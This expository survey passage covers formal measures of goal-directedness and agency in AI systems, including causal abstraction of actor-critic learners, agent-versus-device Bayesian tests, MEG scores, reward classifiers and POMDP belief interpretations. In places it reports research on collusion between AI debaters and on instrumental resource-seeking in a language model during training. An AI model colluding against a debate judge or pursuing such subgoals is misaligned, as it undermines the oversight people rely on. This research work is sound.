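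Jørgensen and colleagues extend this idea to models with mechanism variables. Their *mechanised abstraction* needs two translations. The first, τ, turns values in the detailed model into values in the coarse one, as when votes become totals. The second, ω, turns interventions on detailed mechanisms into interventions on coarse ones. With V for the detailed variables, V* for the coarse ones and y for an intervention, the requirement is

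P(τ(V) after y, in the detailed model) = P(V* after ω(y), in the coarse model)

It must hold for every intervention that ω translates and when nobody intervenes. If a model has several equilibria, the two sides must agree on all of them. The two players who can get stuck at 0 therefore do not reduce to a single agent, because the single agent's model has only the better outcome. An abstraction is *strong* if, in addition, every possible setting of the coarse mechanisms corresponds to some intervention on the detailed ones.

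The framework also needs a definition of an agent that works at either level. Jørgensen and colleagues use an example to explain why a utility should not be a separate variable. One agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible, and another wants as few as possible. If each utility were a separate variable, the two would always move in opposite directions without either causing the other, which a causal graph cannot represent properly.

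A *rationality relation* then lists the policies that count as rational, given a utility function, for each combination of settings of all the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use *best response*, under which the rational policies are those with the highest expected utility given those settings. A part of the model is an agent, relative to that utility function, if its policy is always on the list, and a non-trivial agent if its behaviour also varies.

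### The actor-critic system as a single agent

With these definitions, Jørgensen and colleagues prove what Kenton and colleagues had assumed. Their version of the one-step task has two actions and two states. Let s be the chance that a given action leads to state 1 rather than state 0, and let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward of 1 in the two states. The expected reward of the action is

m = (1 − s) r₀ + s r₁

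In the detailed model, the critic scores each action by computing m, and the actor takes the action with the higher score. The coarse model has no critic, and its single decision is to take the action with the higher m. Substituting the critic's formula into the actor's rule gives the coarse model's rule, which proves that the two models produce the same action for every combination of state and reward probabilities. The translations are simple because action, state and reward have the same values in both models.

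In the coarse model, the chosen action has the highest expected reward in every set of circumstances, so the decision is a best response with reward as the utility. Suppose that left always leads to state 0 and right to state 1, with r₀ = 0.2 and r₁ = 0.8. The agent goes right, but if the two probabilities are swapped, it goes left. Because its behaviour differs between circumstances, it is a non-trivial agent. The path from its action to its utility now passes through the state, and the criterion of Everitt and colleagues gives the result Christiano expected.

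The proof does not cover a fixed critic. Fixing the critic changes something that the coarse model leaves out, so the model cannot represent this intervention, just as the model of three groups cannot represent forcing one person's vote. Describing the system as a single agent is therefore correct only for changes in the world that the critic can learn about. If engineers discard a robot's critic after training and keep the actor, which can choose actions without it, the coarse model will wrongly predict that the robot adapts when the effects of its actions change. The recommender that maximises predicted clicks also needs relearning to adapt.

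The proof also depends on the critic being right about actions that the actor does not take. The critic's utility depends only on the score of the chosen action, so any score for the other action is a best response. Suppose the reward is 0.8 for left and 0.2 for right, but the critic scores left at 0.1 and right at 0.2. The actor goes right, and the critic's prediction for that action is correct. Neither part can improve its utility by changing alone, and the system keeps getting 0.2 indefinitely. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this by specifying a critic that predicts both rewards correctly. Their result therefore describes a learner that has explored enough, and an actor-critic system that has not may behave like the two players stuck at 0.

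In longer tasks, the critic usually has to approximate. Konda and Tsitsiklis use a critic that adds up weighted features of the situation and action, and they show that the features it needs depend on which parameters the actor can change. A critic with the wrong features could steer the actor away from reward even after plenty of exploration. To allow for imperfect learners, Jørgensen and colleagues let the modeller choose a weaker rationality relation, such as one that accepts nearly optimal or locally optimal policies. The same question can then be answered for a realistic system, but a weaker relation establishes only a weaker form of goal pursuit.

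### Parts that respond to nothing

The actor and the critic each adapt, even when considered separately. Jørgensen and colleagues also ask whether parts that do not adapt could form an agent, and they prove that under certain conditions such parts can form at most a trivial one. Each part must have an *independent mechanism*, meaning that it keeps the same rule whatever happens to the other mechanisms. The coarse model must be a strong abstraction and lose no information about the inputs that the parts respond to.

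Because the abstraction is strong, every set of circumstances in the coarse model corresponds to some intervention on the detailed model. The parts keep the same rules for turning inputs into outputs under all these interventions. The coarse model distinguishes all the same inputs, so the combined part must also follow the same rule in every set of circumstances. A non-trivial agent has to follow different rules in at least two, so the combined part can't be one. For example, if none of a hundred thermostats would adapt when its heater started to cool the room, wiring them together does not produce a system that would, as long as the model keeps track of every temperature they read.

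The condition about inputs matters because a fixed rule can otherwise seem to change. The frozen mouse, for example, always sets off towards the cheese it sees. A coarse model might record that the mouse saw cheese but not on which side. If the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, the mouse in this model sets off to the right nine times out of ten. After the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse sets off to the right one time in ten. Its rule seems to have adapted to the cheese's usual place, but only because the model omits which side the cheese was on.

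The proposition does not apply to the bandit algorithm, even though that algorithm, like other learning procedures, consists of rules that never change. The formal statement restricts only the inputs that the coarse model keeps, but the proof works only if the model keeps all of them. When Kenton and colleagues remove the first round of the bandit algorithm from the graph, they remove the inputs to the fixed rule that governs the second. The fixed rules can therefore amount to an agent once the algorithm's history is reduced to a single round.

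In this framework, an agent can consist of parts that nobody would call agents, but those parts must already respond to something. The bandit's update responds to past rewards. In the actor-critic system, the critic's rule responds to the world and the actor's rule responds to the critic. Combining the two rules produces a new goal, because reward is the utility of the whole system but not of either part.

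The proposition rules out the emergence of any adaptation under the stated conditions, whether or not it serves a purpose. A utility that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, so the definition, taken literally, counts any part that varies its behaviour as a non-trivial agent.

This limits how engineers can use the result. Jørgensen and colleagues mention AI debate, a proposed safety method in which two systems argue against each other so that a judge can find the truth. The method fails if the debaters collude, so a proof that they do not form a collective agent would be reassuring. But debaters that learn from each other's arguments do not have independent mechanisms, so this proposition could not provide that proof. Jørgensen and colleagues offer the proposition as a first example and call for a more complete theory of when agency emerges.

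### Countries as agents

In the actor-critic system, the coarse model matches the detailed one exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how well a coarse model works when the match may be only approximate, using a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. With q for the country's own pollution and Q for the world total, a citizen's utility is

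a q − b q² − d Q²

The numbers a, b and d differ between citizens. An intervention lowers a for some of them, as a tax or a campaign might. The detailed model computes the resulting equilibrium among all the citizens. The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form and must predict the five pollution levels.

Jørgensen and colleagues compared three ways of voting. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, citizens report their utility functions, payments make it best for them to report honestly, and the country adopts the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the country adopts the median of the levels citizens vote for. Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn at random decides. The researchers trained a neural network to learn the translation ω from 1,000 sample interventions and tested it on another 500. The baseline always predicts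 the pollution levels that occur without intervention, averaged over draws for the random dictator.

| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Error of the baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

The third method, a random dictator, also turns a country into an agent, because once the dictator is drawn, the country pursues that dictator's utility. The prediction fails because the network has no information about who the dictator is, and no single utility function predicts the country's behaviour across draws.

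The low error for median voting is also weaker evidence than it looks. If a country is an agent with a utility of the assumed form, its pollution in equilibrium is

q = α/2 − δQ

where α and δ are ratios of the numbers in its utility function. Jørgensen and colleagues first estimate δ and then let the network choose α for each country after each intervention. But whatever the pollution levels are, setting α = 2(q + δQ) makes the formula fit them exactly. A flexible enough network could therefore succeed with countries that set their pollution by any predictable rule, including one that serves no goal. The low error shows that the outcomes are predictable from the interventions, and the agent model might contribute little to that.

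Beckers and Halpern had warned that a separately chosen translation of interventions can hide essential differences between two models, and their stricter definitions derive it from the translation of states. Jørgensen and colleagues leave it almost unrestricted because they think any restrictions should come from the application. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly weak assumptions that any neural network matches any algorithm if the translation between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complex. In one experiment, they matched language models with random parameters, which had learned nothing, to an algorithm for working out which person a sentence refers to. The match was perfect on their test, which swaps parts of a network's internal state between inputs and checks whether the output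 changes as the algorithm predicts. As training progressed, simpler translations were enough for a perfect match, so the simplicity of a translation may itself be evidence that the match is real.

By that standard, the actor-critic result is secure, because its translations leave every value unchanged. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves result also has independent support. The citizens' utilities sum to a function of the same form as the country's, so the country is exactly an agent, and the network's estimates of α were within about 1 per cent of the true values. For median voting, a stricter experiment would let each country's α depend only on interventions on its own citizens. The formula, rather than the network, would then have to predict how a country responds when only its neighbours' citizens change their preferences.

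## Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

With median voting, a utility function that the network could adjust freely might have fitted even countries that pursued nothing. A goal is a more convincing explanation if it does better than an explanation that mentions no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the two kinds of explanation by describing a system either as a *device*, with a rule that maps its inputs to its outputs, or as an *agent*, with a utility function that its outputs serve. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

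The two descriptions correspond to Dennett's physical and intentional stances. Orseau and colleagues point out that saying a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain its curved path, which Newton's laws explain directly. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The policy network of the go program AlphaGo is clearly better described as an agent, because a mechanical description would be a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. The network plays well even without searching ahead, so by this standard a frozen policy that plans nothing can still be an agent.

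### Agent or device

Before seeing any behaviour, Orseau and colleagues give the two descriptions equal probability. Afterwards, the probability of an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

In their test, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses each move from its previous move and the kind of cell in front of it. There are 24 possible situations, and about 280 trillion fixed rules that assign a move to each one. An agent aims for one of the balloons. It takes a best step towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and makes a mistake, taking some other step, with probability ε. At the outset, every ε between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

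Suppose the triangle takes 20 steps, and each is the single best step towards the red balloon. The average of (1 − ε)²⁰ over all values of ε is 1/21, and the prior probability of red is 1/4, so an agent would produce this path about once in 84 attempts. Picking directions at random would produce it about once in a trillion attempts.

The table shows how badly each description predicted six paths, measured by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to each path. Lower is better, and a difference of 2.3 means that one description makes the path ten times as probable as the other does.

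| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for magenta, then goes to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

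The roundabout route took 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, but the odds in favour of an agent are nearly 100,000 to 1, compared with about 940 to 1 for the straight path, because the longer path provides more evidence. The probability therefore measures how sure an observer can be that the system has a goal, not how well it pursues that goal.

The fifth path is better described as an agent's only if the observer considers agents that occasionally change their goal, as Orseau and colleagues did. With a fixed goal, the agent's figure worsens from 30.3 to 92.1, and the device becomes the better description. For the random path, the probability of a device is 92 per cent, but both descriptions do worse than assuming that all four directions are equally likely, which gives 138.6.

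Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the method, which they understand as testing whether a goal gives a shorter description of behaviour. First, if a system makes only a single choice between left and right, its policy is already as short as it can be, so a goal cannot shorten it. Second, the method considers only what the system actually does, so it may classify the rock that happens to fit the pipe as an agent. More data can partly answer the first objection, but no amount of data on undisturbed behaviour can answer the second. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) points out that behaviour can also hide agency, because outside constraints may stop a system from doing what it otherwise would.

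### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better a goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, is a score for a policy π with respect to a utility function U. To calculate it, they take every level of expected utility that some policy could reach and find the most random policy that reaches it. From these comparison policies they choose the one that best predicts π. With μ for a comparison policy, D for a decision and n for the number of options at that decision, the definition is

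MEG(π, U) = max over μ of E[ Σ ( log μ(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ]

The sum runs over all the decisions, and the expectation E is over the behaviour that π produces. The logarithms are natural ones.

The comparison policy must have as much *entropy*, or randomness, as possible, because any further regularity would be an assumption that doesn't follow from the goal. Suppose the mouse always chooses to start with its left paw. Among the policies that reach the cheese equally often, one also always starts with the left paw, and it would predict the mouse better than the others. Using it as the comparison would raise the score for the goal of getting cheese because of a habit unrelated to cheese. In the extreme case, π could serve as its own comparison, and every fixed habit would get the top score. The most random policy starts with each paw half the time, so the habit adds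 nothing to the score.

The comparison covers every level of expected utility because a system can pursue a goal badly. If the comparison included only the best policy, mistakes would have a predicted probability of zero, and a single mistake would make the score infinitely low.

For a single decision, the comparison policies have a simple form:

μ(d) is proportional to exp(β × expected utility of d)

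The number β measures how reliably the comparison policy chooses better options. When β is zero, it chooses at random, and when β is large, it nearly always chooses the best one. For tasks with many steps, MacDermott and colleagues give an algorithm that raises β when π scores higher than the comparison policy and lowers it when π scores lower, until the two score the same. The algorithm doesn't need a causal model, but it must run other policies in the environment, so recordings of the system's behaviour are not enough.

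In their version of the mouse example, there is no ice, and the mouse sees which side the cheese is on. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, the best comparison policy does the same, with β equal to log 2. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, and random guessing gives log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. The same calculation can follow the mouse through a training run:

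| Probability of going to the cheese | Average log-probability of the best prediction | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.8 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.95 | −0.20 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

The first 30 percentage points of improvement add 0.19 to the score, and the last 5 add 0.20. The mouse has only become more consistent, but on a graph this late rise might look like a goal suddenly appearing.

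A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance is an accident, and always avoiding the cheese is also unlikely to be an accident. They suggest that anyone who wants such a mouse to score negatively could multiply MEG by −1 whenever the policy does worse than random. Without this change, the score of a mouse that starts training with an aversion to cheese would fall to zero before rising again.

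### What the score guarantees

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG has three properties. One is that adding a constant to the utility function, or multiplying it by any nonzero number, leaves MEG unchanged. Utilities have no natural unit, so a measure that depended on the unit would be arbitrary. Fixing β at 1 would create this dependence. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the average log-probability would then be −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. The multiplier can also be negative, which is why seeking and avoiding cheese score the same.

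The score provably lies between zero and the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy that chooses uniformly at random scores zero, and a policy scores the maximum if it is the only best policy or the only worst one. The maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two options and 6.9 for ten such choices, so raw scores from tasks of different lengths are not comparable.

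Finally, the score is zero if the system's decisions cannot affect the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility, and the most random of them, the uniform policy, predicts no better than guessing. The mouse therefore can't be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather, however regular its habits. For the same reason, MEG is zero for a utility function that values all outcomes equally, which would otherwise fit any behaviour.

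Another theorem shows that if everything connecting the decisions to a target passes through certain intermediate variables, the score for those variables is at least as high as the score for the target. An observer can therefore find evidence tomorrow of a goal that lies a week away. But a high score doesn't show whether the system wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. Kenton and colleagues designed terminal edges to make that distinction.

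### When nobody knows the goal

When an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions. If utility depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three functions to try, because the mouse can prefer getting the cheese, prefer missing it or be indifferent. In larger problems, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network along with β. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the highest MEG.

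Both versions were tested in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row, and with probability 0.3 the wind pushes the system up an extra square. The goal is worth 10, a cliff square −10 and any other square −1.

One experiment used progressively more random policies, with ε again denoting the degree of randomness. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and then 0.9, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20 and then 0.008, and the score for an unknown utility fell from 26.1 to 2.9 and then 0.09. The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal, and measured the best policy for each goal size.

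| Length of the goal region in squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score for the true reward falls as the task gets easier, because doing well is weaker evidence of a goal when many policies would do well. The last row doesn't quite fit this pattern. The first row shows that the search is imperfect, because the maximum it found is lower than the score for the true reward, even though the class it searched includes the true reward.

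The score for an unknown utility stays high because the best policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, just as it would if only those squares were worth anything. The goal that best predicts the policy is therefore narrower than the reward for which the policy is optimal. Someone who inferred the goal from this score would expect the policy to ignore the other goal squares even if the nearest ones were blocked, but a policy trained on the wider reward might well go to them.

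### Classifying policies by the rewards that produce them

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may be too expensive to calculate in large environments. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for something cheaper. They call a policy goal-directed if it is likelier to result from choosing a reward function at random and optimising it than from choosing a policy at random:

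G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

Calculating G directly is impractical, so they generate equal numbers of policies in the two ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that π came from a reward function, then G is p/(1 − p).

G measures whether a policy would suit many goals, so a system devoted to one particular goal may score low. For example, a robot might be able to stay in room A for ever, or go to a junction and then settle in room B or room C. Each room has a random reward, and only the long run matters. Each room is best a third of the time, so it is optimal to leave A two times out of three, whereas a random policy leaves A only half the time. A policy specifies what the robot would do both in A and at the junction, so there are four policies. G is 4/3 for the two that leave A and 2/3 for the two that stay.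 A robot built to guard room A would get the lower score, however single-mindedly it did so.

Xu and Rivera's first experiment supports this. They generated 10,000 small environments with ten states and four actions, in which the system could always stay where it was. Half the policies were optimal for randomly assigned rewards, and half were random. The most useful feature for the classifier was whether a policy stayed put. It rated policies as more goal-directed if they stayed put less and passed through states with more exits. A neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler method.

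Xu and Rivera also wanted to distinguish policies trained on *sparse* rewards, which only a few states carry, from policies trained on *dense* ones. They think of a sparse reward as a simpler goal that requires looking further ahead. In the small environments, their classifiers could not reliably tell the two kinds of policy apart. In Taxi, a game in which a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, they trained 50 policies on each kind of reward, and an ensemble of 40 classifiers learned to distinguish them. But the classifiers rated policies trained on Taxi's own, fairly sparse reward as if they had been trained on dense rewards. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same. They call these tests inconclusive and suspect that the classifiers were measuring how often a policy stays in one place.

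Xu and Rivera also trained copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on school mathematics problems, computing the loss from one random token (a word or piece of a word) in each text, from ten tokens or from all of them. A classifier that used the models' internal activations correctly ranked models trained on a different set of problems by how many tokens their loss had used. This result is about the training signal, since nobody had an independent way to check whether the models whose loss used fewer tokens pursued goals more. Rajcic and Søgaard cite it as an example of how hard it is to distinguish systems with goals from systems without them in accounts based on a system's internals.

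### Following a measure through training

A measure of goal pursuit would be most useful to engineers if it showed when in training the pursuit begins. Xu and Rivera's classifiers did not show this, because their ratings of the Taxi policies stayed near zero after the first few episodes, however long training lasted.

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) tracks two simpler quantities in reinforcement learning, the entropy of the policy and how badly a greedy rule predicts the agent's choices. Entropy fell during training while the greedy rule's predictions got worse, which the paper interprets as a change from undirected exploration to confident, goal-directed behaviour. A fall in entropy alone would be weak evidence of a goal, because a robot that learned always to turn left would show it too. The greedy rule's worsening predictions rule out one simple explanation but don't identify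 a goal, whereas MEG would require a utility function that predicts the choices.

Another approach is to offer a trained policy new choices. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with agents trained to find coloured shapes in mazes, in one or two stages of 3 million steps each. The agents then face 276 test environments, and the outcomes serve as a description of what each agent prefers. This can separate goals that training left indistinguishable, such as reaching red things and reaching crosses when the only target was a red cross.

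Goal-directed behaviour can become more common and then less common during training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) follows the language model OLMo-3 through reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. It counts outputs that show *instrumental convergence*, the pursuit of subgoals, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any goal. On 76 test tasks, these outputs became more common early in training and then declined, to 17 tasks at step 800, 13 at step 1,375 and 9 in the final model, fewer than before this training began. An engineer who tested only one checkpoint could have concluded that the training increased these outputs or that it reduced them, depending on the checkpoint.

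A low score at any stage may also reflect a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that fewer of the agents' moves were optimal in larger grids and in grids with more obstacles, which could happen even if the agents were trying just as hard. To account for ability, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a system's performance with the best it could achieve given its measured capabilities, so even a clumsy system scores 1 if it does its best.

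### Every policy is optimal for something

All these measures face the objection that any behaviour fits some goal. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that every policy is optimal for some reward function. One such function gives 0 for any action the policy might take in a given state and −1 for any other action. If the policy always takes the same action in a given state, it is the only optimal policy for this reward. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function could return 1 for exactly what it does. This is a more serious problem for these measures than the utility function that values everything equally, because the tailor-made function predicts the twitching perfectly and would have the highest possible MEG.

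MacDermott and colleagues reply by measuring goal-directedness only towards variables other than the system's own actions, such as the states of the environment. A utility function then can't simply reward each action for being the one the policy takes. They therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would reveal little.

This helps, but actions leave traces in the environment. Suppose a robot runs clockwise forever around a block of four squares in an open grid. A utility function that rewards being on those squares, without referring to any action, predicts that the robot will stay on the block. This rules out two of its four moves at each step and earns half of the maximum score. Yet running in circles was Orseau and colleagues' clearest example of a device.

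They avoided this result by considering only four goals. Restricting the goals in advance gives the hypothesis some content, because most behaviour then serves none of them. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses a more general restriction, in which only the state at some final time has value. Under this restriction, a robot cannot strictly prefer either of two rooms, B and C, if it ends in B when it could have ended in C, and from another starting point ends in C when it could have ended in B. The restriction therefore excludes some behaviour, but it also excludes some real goals, such as a guard's goal of keeping up a patrol. For a trained policy, the training can justify the choice of goals, since a reward that depends on outcomes is unlikely to produce a policy that values running in circles.

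The remaining option is to allow every goal but penalise complicated ones. Xu and Rivera describe a measure of this kind by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy. For each utility function, it takes the length of the shortest description of any policy that does at least as well as π, and subtracts the length of the shortest description of the utility function. The score of π is the largest difference over all utility functions. The twitching creature scores close to zero because a utility function that fits it has to list the twitches, so its description is about as long as the policy's.

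Description length ignores computing time. A program that works through every possible game of go is short, although it would never finish, so even perfect play has a short description. Orseau and colleagues found the same problem in the most general version of their own method, where any agent can be redescribed as a device by adding a planner of fixed length. Counting computing time as well would weaken this effect. But the planning in the agent description is not counted, so almost everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest penalising goals more heavily.

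A preference for simplicity also fails to settle which goal a system has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a policy can be divided into a goal and a method of pursuing it in more than one way, and that even a reasonable preference for simple explanations can't distinguish the true division from others that are badly wrong about what the system wants. The mouse that always avoids cheese may hate cheese and be good at avoiding it, or love cheese and always choose the worst way to get it, and the two explanations are about equally simple. Observing the policy in more environments doesn't help. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as rational, which can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

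This is less of a problem for MEG than for an attempt to infer a system's preferences, because the mouse's behaviour depends on the cheese under either explanation. MEG can measure that dependence correctly without showing whether the mouse likes cheese. But a high score for a goal is poor evidence that the system would want the same thing if it were more competent.

### A high score without adaptation

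The rock in the pipe can have a high MEG with respect to blocking the water even though it fails the adaptation test. Suppose we treat its size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe. The rock's actual size is then the only optimal policy, so its MEG is log 10, or 2.30, which is the maximum.

The same happens with the frozen mouse on the ice, which always sets off towards the cheese it sees. Its MEG is 0.69 on the usual ice, because this is the single best rule, and still 0.69 when the ice reverses, because the rule is then the single worst. A mouse that relearns also scores 0.69 before and after the reversal, so measuring MEG again in the changed environment does not distinguish the two mice.

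The opposite can happen early in training. A mouse that still chooses at random scores zero, although the learning procedure changing its policy may already pass the adaptation test.

An engineer can use MEG to predict how a finished system will behave under familiar conditions without retraining anything, and can compare checkpoints to see how consistent a policy has become. MacDermott and colleagues caution that the score depends on where the policy spends its time, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves differ. The adaptation test is the relevant one for predicting behaviour after the effects of the system's actions change.

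An experimenter can also combine the two if the score can be positive or negative. They would calculate it on the usual ice, reverse the ice, allow time for learning and calculate it again. The frozen mouse's score would fall from 0.69 to −0.69, while the mouse that relearned would score 0.69 both times.

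## What an adaptive system must contain: beliefs, goals and world models

A mouse that relearns after the ice reverses must carry some trace of the change, or it could not behave differently afterwards. MEG measures only the behaviour, and the adaptation test detects only that the rule has changed, so neither examines the trace. Some researchers ask whether a machine's internal states could stand for beliefs about the world. Others prove how much information about the world competent behaviour must carry.

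### Internal states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that an observer knows exactly how a machine works. At each step the machine receives an input, moves to a new internal state, perhaps partly by chance, and produces an output that depends only on its state. The observer then proposes a POMDP, with its hidden states, observations, actions and rewards, and an *interpretation map*, which assigns a probability distribution over the hidden states to each internal state. This distribution is the belief that the observer attributes to the machine. The machine and the POMDP together count as an agent if they meet two conditions:

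- Whenever an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief assigned to that state is the one that Bayes' rule gives, starting from the previous belief.
- In every internal state, the machine's output is the action with the highest expected total reward, given the belief assigned to that state.

With b for the old belief, a for the action, s for the observation and κ(h′, s | h, a) for the probability that hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and observation s, the first condition requires the new belief to be

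b′(h′) = Σ κ(h′, s | h, a) b(h) / P(s | b, a)

The sum runs over the old hidden states h, and the denominator is the total probability of the observation.

The hidden states and rewards are part of the interpretation. They need not exist in the machine or its surroundings, and the machine never receives the rewards. Biehl and Virgo ask only whether a description in terms of goals is consistent with how the machine works, whereas Orseau and colleagues ask whether such a description predicts behaviour better than a mechanical one.

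### A robot mouse with two internal states

Suppose a robot mouse has two internal states, L and R, and a smell sensor that reports "left" or "right" at each step. Each report puts the robot in the matching state, whatever its previous state was. The robot goes left in L and right in R.

For the interpretation, suppose that a fair coin toss decides at each step which side gets the cheese, and that the sensor is right 80 per cent of the time. Going to the cheese earns a reward of 1, and going to the other side earns 0. State L stands for the belief that the cheese is on the left with probability 0.8, and state R for the belief that it is on the left with probability 0.2.

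The beliefs update correctly. Before each report, the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. After a report of "left", Bayes' rule gives

P(cheese on the left) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

which is the belief assigned to L, and the same calculation works for R. The previous state makes no difference to the answer because the coin toss is new each time, which suits a robot that forgets its previous state. The actions are also optimal. In L, going left earns 0.8 on average and going right earns 0.2, and neither choice affects where the cheese will be next. The robot therefore meets both conditions.

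It fails them if the observer proposes that the cheese stays on the same side 90 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, the probability that the cheese is on the left should then be 0.80 after one report of "left" and 0.92 after two. The robot is in state L both times, so one state would have to stand for two beliefs. Choosing a different pair of beliefs would not help, because when the cheese tends to stay put, the new belief must depend on the old one, but the robot's new state does not depend on its old one. The robot also chooses the wrong action after "left", "left" and then "right". It goes right, although the cheese is still on the left with probability 0.56.

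The conditions can therefore rule out a particular POMDP, but the observer can try others. The same robot also meets the conditions when interpreted as a mouse that wants to avoid cheese and has a sensor that is wrong 80 per cent of the time. State L then stands for the belief that the cheese is probably on the right, and going left is the best way to avoid it. Even a rock meets the conditions if the observer treats it as a machine with one state and one output, because the only available action is always the best one.

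The attributed beliefs don't have to be true, either. If the real sensor broke and gave random readings, the robot's beliefs would be wrong but would still update consistently. For the same reason, the robot would still pass if somebody reversed the ice under it, although its fixed rules would fail the adaptation test.

To show that less trivial cases exist, Biehl and Virgo built a machine from a two-state POMDP that Edward Sondik had solved in 1978. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability of the first hidden state. If the number is 0.5 and the machine receives the first of its two possible inputs, the number changes to 0.648, as Bayes' rule requires. As in Sondik's solution, the machine gives one output when the number is below 0.1188 and the other otherwise.

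However, a machine that only approximates Bayes' rule has no interpretation with that POMDP, even if its errors are tiny. This limits how far the criterion applies to large neural networks.

### Beliefs in a learning rule

A learning procedure also has an internal state, its parameters, so the criterion can apply to it as well as to a policy. In the one-parameter system, for example, each step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves the output 8 per cent of the way towards the right answer. Suppose the input is always 2 but the right answers arrive one at a time and vary.

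Engineers use the Kalman filter, an application of Bayes' rule, to track a drifting quantity from noisy measurements. In the simplest case, the filter settles into moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new measurement. This fraction is 8 per cent if the variance of the drift per step is about 0.7 per cent of the variance of the noise. An observer can therefore interpret w as a belief that the right answer is now around 2w, and attribute to the procedure the goal of making the squared error small. The best guess for that goal is the mean of the belief, which is what the system outputs. Gradient descent meets both conditions, apart from a technical restriction to beliefs with finitely many possible values.

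Interpreting the procedure as a Kalman filter shows that a learning rate of 0.01 suits a world in which the right answer drifts slowly. With a learning rate of 0.3, each step moves the output 240 per cent of the way towards the latest answer. The interpretation does not apply at that rate, because a Kalman filter for this problem never overshoots a measurement. The procedure does not calculate a probability at either rate, although at 0.01 the subtraction has the same effect as a Bayesian update.

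### Beliefs and goals from behaviour alone

Because a system's internal workings are often unknown, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) consider only its outward behaviour in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They assume an observer knows how likely each output would be after every possible sequence of inputs and outputs. The system may be any stochastic process with finitely many inputs and outputs, as long as its outputs never depend on later inputs.

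The observer imagines an environment that responds to the system's outputs and produces a success signal that the system cannot see. McGregor and colleagues call this a *teleo-environment*. Its responses represent the system's beliefs about the world, and its success signal represents the system's goal. The interpretation is permissible if no other policy would have a higher chance of succeeding at least once.

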